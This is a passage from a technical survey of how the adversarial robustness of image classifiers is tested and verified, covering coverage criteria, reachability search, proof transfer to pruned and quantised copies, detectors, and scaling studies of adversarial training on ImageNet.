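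The results also varied between networks of similar size. On the 56-layer ResNet, five of the eight correlations with attack success were moderately positive, between 0.52 and 0.59. On a 121-layer DenseNet with about as many neurons, one correlation was −0.83. Coverage may therefore be useful on some networks, but a tester can't tell in advance which ones.

An MNIST experiment shows one way coverage can be misleading. Pictures of the digit 8 tend to activate more neurons than pictures of other digits. When Harel-Canada and colleagues altered a balanced set of digits to raise its coverage by about 40%, the network labelled 45% of them "8", so the labels became less varied as coverage rose.

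Yan and colleagues asked whether training on high-coverage tests makes a network more robust. They used eight networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In each of ten rounds, they picked the 250 adversarial images that raised coverage most, added them to the training set and retrained the network. Coverage grew, but its correlations with their robustness measures were only between −0.4 and 0.4.

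They also found that networks retrained on coverage-guided examples resisted similar examples but not PGD. Adversarial training with PGD had the opposite result. Coverage-guided tools often blur or rotate a picture or add black rectangles, which can change it far more than a small ℓ∞ radius allows. These tools can therefore find failures outside the range PGD searches, but a tester could apply the same changes without measuring coverage.

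Tests can activate every neuron in a network and still miss inputs that it misclassifies. Suppose the margin is 1 + v₁ − v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the outputs of two ReLU neurons. A successful test with v₁ = v₂ = 1 gives a margin of 1 and activates both neurons, so neuron coverage is already 100%. An input with v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 3 gives a margin of −1, which reverses the answer without activating any new neuron. In ordinary software, running a new statement usually exercises a new function, but the same neuron can contribute to both right and wrong answers.

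### The replies, and tests on ImageNet classifiers

Yuan and colleagues accept that earlier criteria correlate little with the quality of a test suite, but they argue that those criteria measure the wrong thing. They describe NLC's ability to find prediction errors as promising. Others have also kept proposing new criteria, and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists examples from as late as 2024.

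Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined NLC on versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2 pre-trained for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kim also introduced surprise adequacy, a competing approach, but most of the paper's criticisms of NLC are easy to check.

One problem with NLC is that adding tests can lower it. If a neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, its variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite still contains the original tests. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise coverage, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the result is 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the result is 100.

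Kim and colleagues shuffled each test set 20 times to measure how much the order affects NLC. Depending on the network, the lowest NLC was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. The last layer also supplied more than 89% of the total on every network, so NLC mostly describes that layer, although it is meant to be a layer-wise measure. Testers could fix the order and report each layer separately, but NLC has no maximum, so they still wouldn't know when to stop testing.

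This study covers ImageNet classifiers of a realistic size, but it doesn't establish whether NLC predicts their failures. Kim and colleagues object to the experiments in which Yuan and colleagues compare the quality of test suites, because those experiments assume in advance which suites should score higher. They don't object to the design of the experiments that use NLC to guide test generation.

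The largest networks in this line of work are language models. Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, including one with 7 billion parameters. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, and using coverage to guide test generation produced only about 3 to 5% more adversarial examples. Coverage tracked variety better, rising with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with a more even balance of categories in 30 of 33. If image classifiers behave similarly, coverage could help a tester notice that a test set is too uniform, but it wouldn't be good evidence of robustness.

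### Tests from image generators

An altered image is a useful test only if its correct label is known. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and DeepTest, a similar tool, had turned many driving scenes into completely white images while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer. No driver could steer by such an image, so a wrong answer on it isn't a fault in the network.

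Generative models can make larger changes to a picture while keeping it realistic. A tester starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and adjusts the numbers that control the generator until the label changes. Each attempt takes one run of the generator and one of the classifier, so the method works on very large networks.

The generated picture must then be valid, meaning that people recognise it as the kind of picture the classifier is for, and it must still show the original object. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) treats automatic validity checks as only a proxy for human judgement. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) counts the failures that remain after both checks. If a generator reports 1,000 failures, but only 800 of the pictures are valid and only 560 of those still show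 the original object, the other 440 provide no information about the classifier's accuracy.

Checking labels is harder on ImageNet. Almost anyone can recognise a handwritten 3, but ImageNet has many dog breeds, and a small change to the generator's settings could turn a golden retriever into another breed. The classifier would then be right to change its answer. People also disagree about ambiguous pictures. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, individual choices differed from the majority on roughly one picture in seven. Human checking also takes the same time per picture whatever the network's size, so it can become the most time-consuming part of the process.

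### Searches that vary only a few inputs

Some search methods can prove robustness without analysing individual neurons. DeepGO, from *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), needs only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how fast the margin can change.

Suppose a single input value x varies from 0 to 1, the margin is 1 at x = 0 and 1.4 at x = 1, and K is 2. The margin can't fall below 1 − 2x or below 1.4 − 2(1 − x). These lines cross at x = 0.4, where both equal 0.2, so two runs of the network are enough to prove that the margin is at least 0.2 everywhere. If K is 4, the lines cross where both equal −0.8, which doesn't prove that the margin stays positive. DeepGO then runs the network at the crossing point, draws new lines from there and repeats until the bounds are tight enough.

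With two inputs, the method searches over the second input for each value of the first that it tries. According to the paper, performance doesn't depend on the size of the network. This is true of the number of runs, but each run takes longer on a larger network.

The main limit is the number of input values. If searching over each value takes ten runs, varying the three colour values of one pixel together takes 1,000 runs, or five seconds at five milliseconds each. Varying ten values together takes ten billion runs, or 1.6 years. Varying all 150,528 values of the retriever photograph would take a number of runs with more than 150,000 digits.

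The proof also depends on K being large enough. A related method, in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), estimates K by taking the steepest slope between the points it has tried and multiplying it by a factor above 1. Like the CLEVER estimate, this estimate can be too low, and then the computed bound may be false.

Game-based search treats changing a picture as a game in which one player picks a part of the picture and the other decides how to change its pixels. One successful sequence of moves is enough to find a wrong label, so the search can work as an attack on large networks. To prove that there is no wrong label, the search has to rule out every combination of moves on a grid of pictures and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the pictures in between. A full photograph has far too many combinations for this, even if the search can skip many of them.

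### What random tests can establish

Random testing gives a guarantee of a different kind. Suppose a classifier fails on an unknown share p of all pictures from some source, and a tester draws n of them independently. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 random tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. A single failure raises that limit to about 0.16%, or roughly 4.7/n for n tests.

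This rule applies to a network of any size. At five milliseconds per run, the 3,000 tests needed to establish a limit of 0.1% take 15 seconds, and the 3 million needed for a limit of one in a million take about four hours. If the tests are new photographs, people also have to label them, which takes far longer. An error rate of 0.1% may still be too high, since a car that classifies 1,000 signs a day could misread one every day.

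Tests can put an upper limit on a classifier's failure rate only if they are a random sample from the same source as the pictures it will receive in use. Tests on photographs taken on sunny days don't limit the failure rate in snow. Tests that a coverage tool has selected or constructed aren't a random sample, so a thousand of them without a failure give no limit on the failure rate, however high their coverage.

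Even a very low failure rate does not show how a network behaves in the worst case. An attacker may easily find a failure that random tests would almost never reach, and conformal guarantees have the same limitation.

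## Do results on small models carry over to large pre-trained classifiers?

Most of the proofs described so far concern networks with fewer than four million parameters, and researchers tried many of the attacks and tests on networks of similar size. A company that uses a pre-trained classifier with hundreds of millions of parameters needs to know which of these results apply to that classifier. A proof about one network applies to another only under strict conditions. An empirical finding, such as that a certain kind of training helps, may also hold for larger networks, but someone has to test it on them.

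### The margin argument

A robustness proof covers only the network that was verified. If a verifier proves that a small network g is robust on the retriever photograph, the proof gives no information about a large classifier f unless something connects the two networks, such as a limit on how far their scores differ.

Let g's margin be at least m everywhere in the perturbation set, and let each of f's scores be within δ of g's on every picture in it. Then f's score for "golden retriever" is at most δ lower than g's, and its score for any other label is at most δ higher, so

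margin of f ≥ m − 2δ

and f keeps the label if 2δ is less than m. With m = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, f's margin is at least 0.1. With δ = 0.3 the formula gives −0.1, and the question stays open.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of argument to pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. Li, Liu and colleagues verify the pruned network, which needs less capacity on their specialised hardware, and then extend the guarantee to the original. Their MNIST network has only 96 hidden neurons and about 53,000 parameters.

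δ is hard to establish because the limit has to hold for every picture in the perturbation set, including the ones an attacker would choose, so comparing the two networks on test images isn't enough. If f has an adversarial example in the set, its margin there is zero or less while g's is at least m, so at least one score must differ between the networks by m/2 or more. A proof that 2δ is less than m is therefore already a robustness proof for f, and the small network saves work only if the difference between the two networks is easier to bound than f itself.

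There is no reason to expect the condition for carrying results over to hold between two separately trained networks. They may label even unaltered photographs differently, and the condition fails wherever they do. It is more likely to hold if one network is a slightly modified copy of the other.

### Proof transfer to quantised and pruned copies

Engineers often modify a trained network to make it run faster. They may prune it or quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. The modified network usually gives nearly the same answers, but it is a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't cover it.

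Adding up the largest possible rounding errors gives a limit on the difference that is too loose to help. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and quantisation rounds its weights to 256 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. Each weight moves by at most 0.0039, but if all the errors push in the same direction, the neuron's value can change by as much as 3.9. That could exceed the whole margin, even though it counts the errors from only one layer.

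Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, reuse part of the original proof instead. Their tool, FANC, works in three steps:

1. In a middle layer of the original network, it finds a region of values from which the remaining layers always give the right label. This region is called a template.
2. It adjusts the template so that the same is true of the copy's remaining layers.
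3. It bounds the copy's values only up to the middle layer. If they all lie inside the template, the proof is complete.

In the paper's small example, one input ranges from 0 to 0.1 and another from 0.3 to 0.4. A neuron multiplies both by 5 and adds them, so its value is between 1.5 and 2.5. If the copy of the network multiplies the first input by 6 instead, the range becomes 1.5 to 2.6. A template that allows values from 1 to 3 for this neuron would cover both networks. The verifier could then skip the later layers every time it checked another change to the same image.

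Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. It proved as many properties as DeepZ, the verifier it builds on, with a median speedup of 1.55 times for quantised copies of the networks and 1.48 times for pruned ones. The highest speedups were 4.1 and 2.8 times respectively.

Later tools haven't changed this picture much. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that chooses the layers and the number of templates automatically. It reports speedups over verification without templates of up to 2.10 times on MNIST networks and 1.86 times on CIFAR-10 networks. The average speedup over existing ways of reusing templates was only 1.13 times, and the new method was sometimes slightly slower.

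*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses conflicts, which are combinations of on/off ReLU states that a verifier has already ruled out. Many conflicts from the original network remained valid in quantised copies, which suggests that rounding the weights leaves most ReLUs in the same state. Pruning changed the relations between neurons more, so the search took longer.

Another approach is to verify the difference between the two networks directly. A verifier that follows both through each layer can cancel the parts they share, as linear bounds cancelled the x₂ terms in the earlier example. This makes the problem much easier when the networks are closely related. VeryDiff, the tool from *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), uses this method to prove that a pruned network behaves like its original. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speedup over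 α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold.

Proof transfer still can't provide guarantees for a large classifier if the original network has none. FANC starts from a proof about the original network. If no verifier can prove a ResNet-50 robust at 4/255, FANC has no proof to transfer to the quantised version, which has as many neurons as the original.

### Detectors that worked on digits

Even without a proof, we can ask whether a general finding on small networks holds for large ones. For rankings of defences, the evidence is discouraging. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods that try to recognise and reject adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

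Two of these methods train a network on adversarial examples so that it learns to flag them. One adds an "adversarial" label to the classifier, and the other uses a separate detector. On MNIST, they caught 98.5% and 98% of adversarial examples from a strong attack that took no account of the detector. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant also rejecting 40% of unaltered images, which would make the classifier useless for most purposes. The developers hadn't claimed that either method worked on CIFAR-10, but a reader of the MNIST results could easily have assumed so.

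Even the MNIST results held only when the attacker didn't know about the detector. When Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack, it succeeded every time against both methods. The average Euclidean length of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for the first method and 2.31 for the second. On CIFAR-10, it rose by less than 5%. Of the ten methods, five gave no additional robustness against an adapted attack, three gave a little, and two were effective only on simple datasets.

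The networks in this comparison were all small, so the results changed because of the move from digits to photographs. MNIST images have plain backgrounds and many pixels that never vary, which may give a detector clues that photographs don't. Carlini and Wagner therefore warn against evaluating a defence on MNIST alone. Success on CIFAR-10 is better evidence, but ImageNet photographs have 49 times as many input values as CIFAR-10 images.

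### Scaling laws on CIFAR-10

The effect of size on adversarial training has held up better. Kurakin and colleagues first applied adversarial training to ImageNet in 2017 and obtained robustness mainly to single-step attacks. Researchers have since trained much larger networks against stronger attacks.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked explicitly what small training runs predict about larger ones. They trained eight convolutional networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million computer-generated CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

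loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second shrinks as D grows, but E remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

By this formula, a developer with a larger computing budget should increase N and D at about the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the developer should use about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters, which was too many for its training budget. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about one percentage point more than the larger network.

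The formula also gave useful predictions beyond the runs used to fit it. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to guide the training of a larger network on 500 million samples, which reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Because of that score, the network later became the base for the MeanSparse add-on. The result is good evidence that small runs can predict moderately larger ones if the design, dataset and training method stay the same.

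Their longer extrapolation is much less certain. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations. Their best network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends almost a billion times beyond the data.

A separate experiment gives some support for the 90% limit. The best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images, either through ordinary mistakes or because of AutoAttack. Three members of the research team tried to label the same altered images. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. The three people's average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, assuming they would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's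 robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The 90% limit is partly a result of changing 32-pixel images by up to 8/255, and the panel was only three people from the research team. The same limit may not apply to ImageNet photographs at 4/255. Bartoldson and colleagues say that vision transformers on ImageNet still need testing.

### Adversarial training with a billion parameters

Wang tested adversarial training on ImageNet at a much larger scale, with a method called AdvXL. To limit computation, most of the training uses shrunken images and attacks of one or two steps. A short final stage uses full-size images and three-step attacks. With 14-pixel patches, an 84-pixel image has 36 patches and a 224-pixel image has 256, so each training step on the smaller images takes far less computation. Wang estimates that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times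 as much computation.

The table shows results for three sizes of vision transformer, base (B), large (L) and huge (H). Robust accuracy is measured under a 20-step PGD attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, and computation is relative to the first row. The larger datasets supplement the standard ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images.

| Network | Additional training data | Computation | Unaltered | Robust accuracy |
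|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million images) | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
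| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion images) | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Robustness kept improving beyond the size of ViT-L, but the small dataset limited the gain. In the first three rows, ViT-H took more than three times as much computation as ViT-L and was only 0.2 points better. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, it was 2.2 points ahead. More varied data also helped on its own, raising ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points without any additional computation.

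The largest network, ViT-g/14, has 1,013 million parameters. It classified 83.9% of unaltered photographs correctly and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The best earlier network in Wang's comparison, a Swin-L with 197 million parameters, scored 11.4 points lower under AutoAttack. Training ViT-g/14 took about 12 times as much computation as training the Swin-L. Wang trained ViT-g/14 only against ℓ∞ changes, but it also reached 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 2, where no earlier network in the comparison exceeded 56.2%.

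Adversarial training therefore still works at a billion parameters, and enlarging the network and dataset together helps on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. But the larger networks usually also had more data and longer training, so the 71.0% can't be credited to size alone. Like every result from an attack, it is also an upper estimate of true robustness.

More recent evidence from text classifiers is consistent with this. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the number of adversarial training examples needed to reach a target falls with network size N as N^−0.42. A network ten times as large would need only 38% as many examples, but if each example took ten times as much computation, total computation would still almost quadruple. Networks trained with a weaker attack didn't reach the target at any size, so size didn't make up for poor adversarial training. Text and image attacks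 work differently, so this exponent shouldn't be used for image classifiers.

### Designs that change places

Larger networks generally gain from adversarial training, but the best design at one size may not be the best at another. In Wang's experiments, a ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet alone had 54.2% robust accuracy, compared with 52.5% for a ViT-B. With larger versions of both and the LAION-400M images, the ViT had 62.2% and the ConvNeXt 58.5%. Wang changed the model size and the data together, so it is unclear which reversed the order.

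*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* finds that small changes to a network's design also have a significant effect on robustness, especially using convolutions instead of a single patch-cutting step at the start. The changes help even more against types of attack not used in training.

Parameter count predicts robustness poorly when designs differ. *EasyRobust* (2025) compares ImageNet networks after adversarial training, at a radius of 4/255. A small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, had robust accuracy 4.3 points higher than ResNet-50, which is similar in size. VGG13 had the lowest robust accuracy, 23.08%, although it has about five times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

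Some improvements to training carry over to ImageNet, but the gains are small. *Generalist++* (2025) is a method for reducing the drop in accuracy that adversarial training causes. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy by 0.92 points. Gains this small are hard to interpret without knowing how much the results vary between training runs of the same network.

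### How much one training run can mislead

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Two networks can therefore have the same design and training data but different seeds. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much the seed affects verification.

Le and Cao trained ten small ResNets on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. All the images were greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. Training stopped once a network reached a set accuracy, so the networks in each group were almost equally accurate. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 images for every network in a group, with a limit of five minutes per image.

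| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Among the MNIST networks, the share proved robust had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, about 500 times that of accuracy (0.057 points). The largest gap in this share between two seeds was 83 points, so a researcher who trained just one of these networks could have got a very different result depending on the seed.

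The choice of radius makes the spread look especially large. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the average score falls by about 30 points for every 0.001, so a spread of 29 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in radius, or about a seventh of 0.007. The networks differ far less in the size of the changes they can provably withstand than in their scores at one radius. Some of the spread may also come from how easy each network is to verify rather than how robust it is.

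Le and Cao compare their spreads with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and Le and Cao conclude that such results are likely to be unconvincing. That conclusion goes too far, because their networks had ordinary training, while most of the 11 papers concern networks trained or designed for certification. When *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* retrained networks of that kind, the results came close to the published ones, which suggests a much smaller spread.

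For ordinary networks, however, the warning is justified. Suppose a researcher wants to show that one design beats another by five points, and requires that gap to be two standard errors. This would take about 270 training runs per design with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and about 12 with the 6 points typical of the Mars networks. Comparing one network of each design would be worthless in the first case and weak evidence in the second.

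Choosing the best of several seeds isn't a reliable remedy. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so some networks were consistently easier to prove robust. On the Mars images it fell as low as 0.311, so a seed that did well on one half could easily be average on the other.

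This variation between seeds weakens general claims based on one network, such as "ResNets of this type are 80% provable". A proof about a particular network still holds, whatever seed produced it. Repeating the experiment on ViT-g would be impractical, because one training run already takes an enormous amount of computation and the experiment would need ten. It is therefore unknown whether the spread for large classifiers is smaller or larger than for these networks.

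### Does pre-training help on its own?

Most large classifiers in use are extensively pre-trained on ordinary images but not adversarially trained. They are often more robust than smaller networks to blur, bad weather and unusual styles. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) measured this on 36 vision models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests included random changes, masked areas, common image corruptions, and drawings or other artistic versions of familiar objects.

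On average, ten times as much training data reduced the failure rate by 3.2%, and a network ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. At those rates, increasing the training data about 18,000-fold, from the smallest set to the largest, would help roughly as much as making the network ten times as large. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more data. The models also differed in design and training method, so these averages don't show the effect of changing size alone.

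Zimmerli calls the tests attacks, but none of them uses gradients to search for the worst change to a particular image. Good results without such a search don't show how a classifier would perform in the worst case. The ordinary ResNet-50 on RobustBench, for example, has a robust accuracy of zero.

An improvement on natural changes is therefore weak evidence of robustness to worst-case changes. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) similarly argues that when giving a model more computation at answer time improves its results on ordinary data, it doesn't necessarily improve them on adversarial data. Wang's networks did gain worst-case robustness from web-scale data, but they were trained on adversarial versions of those images, so their success doesn't show that the same images would have helped without the attacks.

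### What happens after fine-tuning

Companies usually fine-tune a pre-trained classifier, which means training it further on their own images, and this changes its weights. They then have to redo or transfer any proof about the original network. They also have to measure the fine-tuned network's robust accuracy again, because ordinary fine-tuning trains the network only to classify unaltered images correctly.

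How much robustness could be lost depends on which layers change. Suppose the company replaces only the last layer and freezes the rest. Let h(x) be the list of values that the frozen layers pass on, and suppose that no change within the perturbation set moves this list by a Euclidean length of more than d. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the new layer's weights for two labels, the margin between them can fall by at most

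‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ × d

With d = 0.5 and a weight difference of length 2, a margin above 1 is safe. The new classifier can therefore inherit robustness from the frozen layers if its margins are large enough relative to its weights. If fine-tuning changes every layer, d can change too, and this guarantee no longer applies.

In Wang's experiments, a short final stage of training with attacks had a large effect on robustness. After training on 112-pixel images with one-step attacks, a ViT-B had 39.3% robust accuracy. Another 20 epochs on full-size images with three-step attacks raised this to 52.5%. Using one-step attacks in the final stage instead gave 50.6% robust accuracy, but accuracy on unaltered images was two points higher than with three-step attacks. These results are for fine-tuning on the same task, so they don't show what happens when a company fine-tunes a robust network on new images without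 attacks. But since 20 epochs added 13 points, it would be unwise to assume that ordinary fine-tuning leaves robustness unchanged.

Zimmerli also found that adversarial fine-tuning made ResNet-50 networks more robust to changes in an image's structure but not to changes in its colours. A company that fine-tunes against one kind of change should therefore test the others separately.

### Which findings have carried over

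The table covers only the evidence above. "Untested" means that these studies don't answer the question for large image classifiers.

| Finding on small networks or datasets | Result so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A proof also covers a separately trained large network | Failed | The margin argument needs a proof about the large network itself |
| Parts of a proof help to verify a quantised or pruned copy | Carried over to the copies | Ugare and colleagues, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks; untested on ImageNet classifiers |
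| Detectors catch adversarial examples on MNIST | Failed on CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner |
| Adversarial training improves robustness under attack | Carried over | Wang, up to 1,013 million parameters |
| Larger networks need more training data to become more robust | Carried over | Bartoldson and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Wang on ImageNet |
| Robust accuracy levels off near 90% | Untested | Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated this for CIFAR-10 only |
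| ConvNeXt is more robust than a vision transformer | Failed | Wang found the reverse with larger networks and more data |
| Certified robustness varies widely between seeds | Untested | Le and Cao used only small networks with ordinary training |
| Better results on natural changes mean better worst-case robustness | Untested by the scaling study | Zimmerli used no gradient attacks; the ordinary ResNet-50 is a counterexample |
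| Robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning on a new task | Untested | Wang fine-tuned with attacks on the same task |
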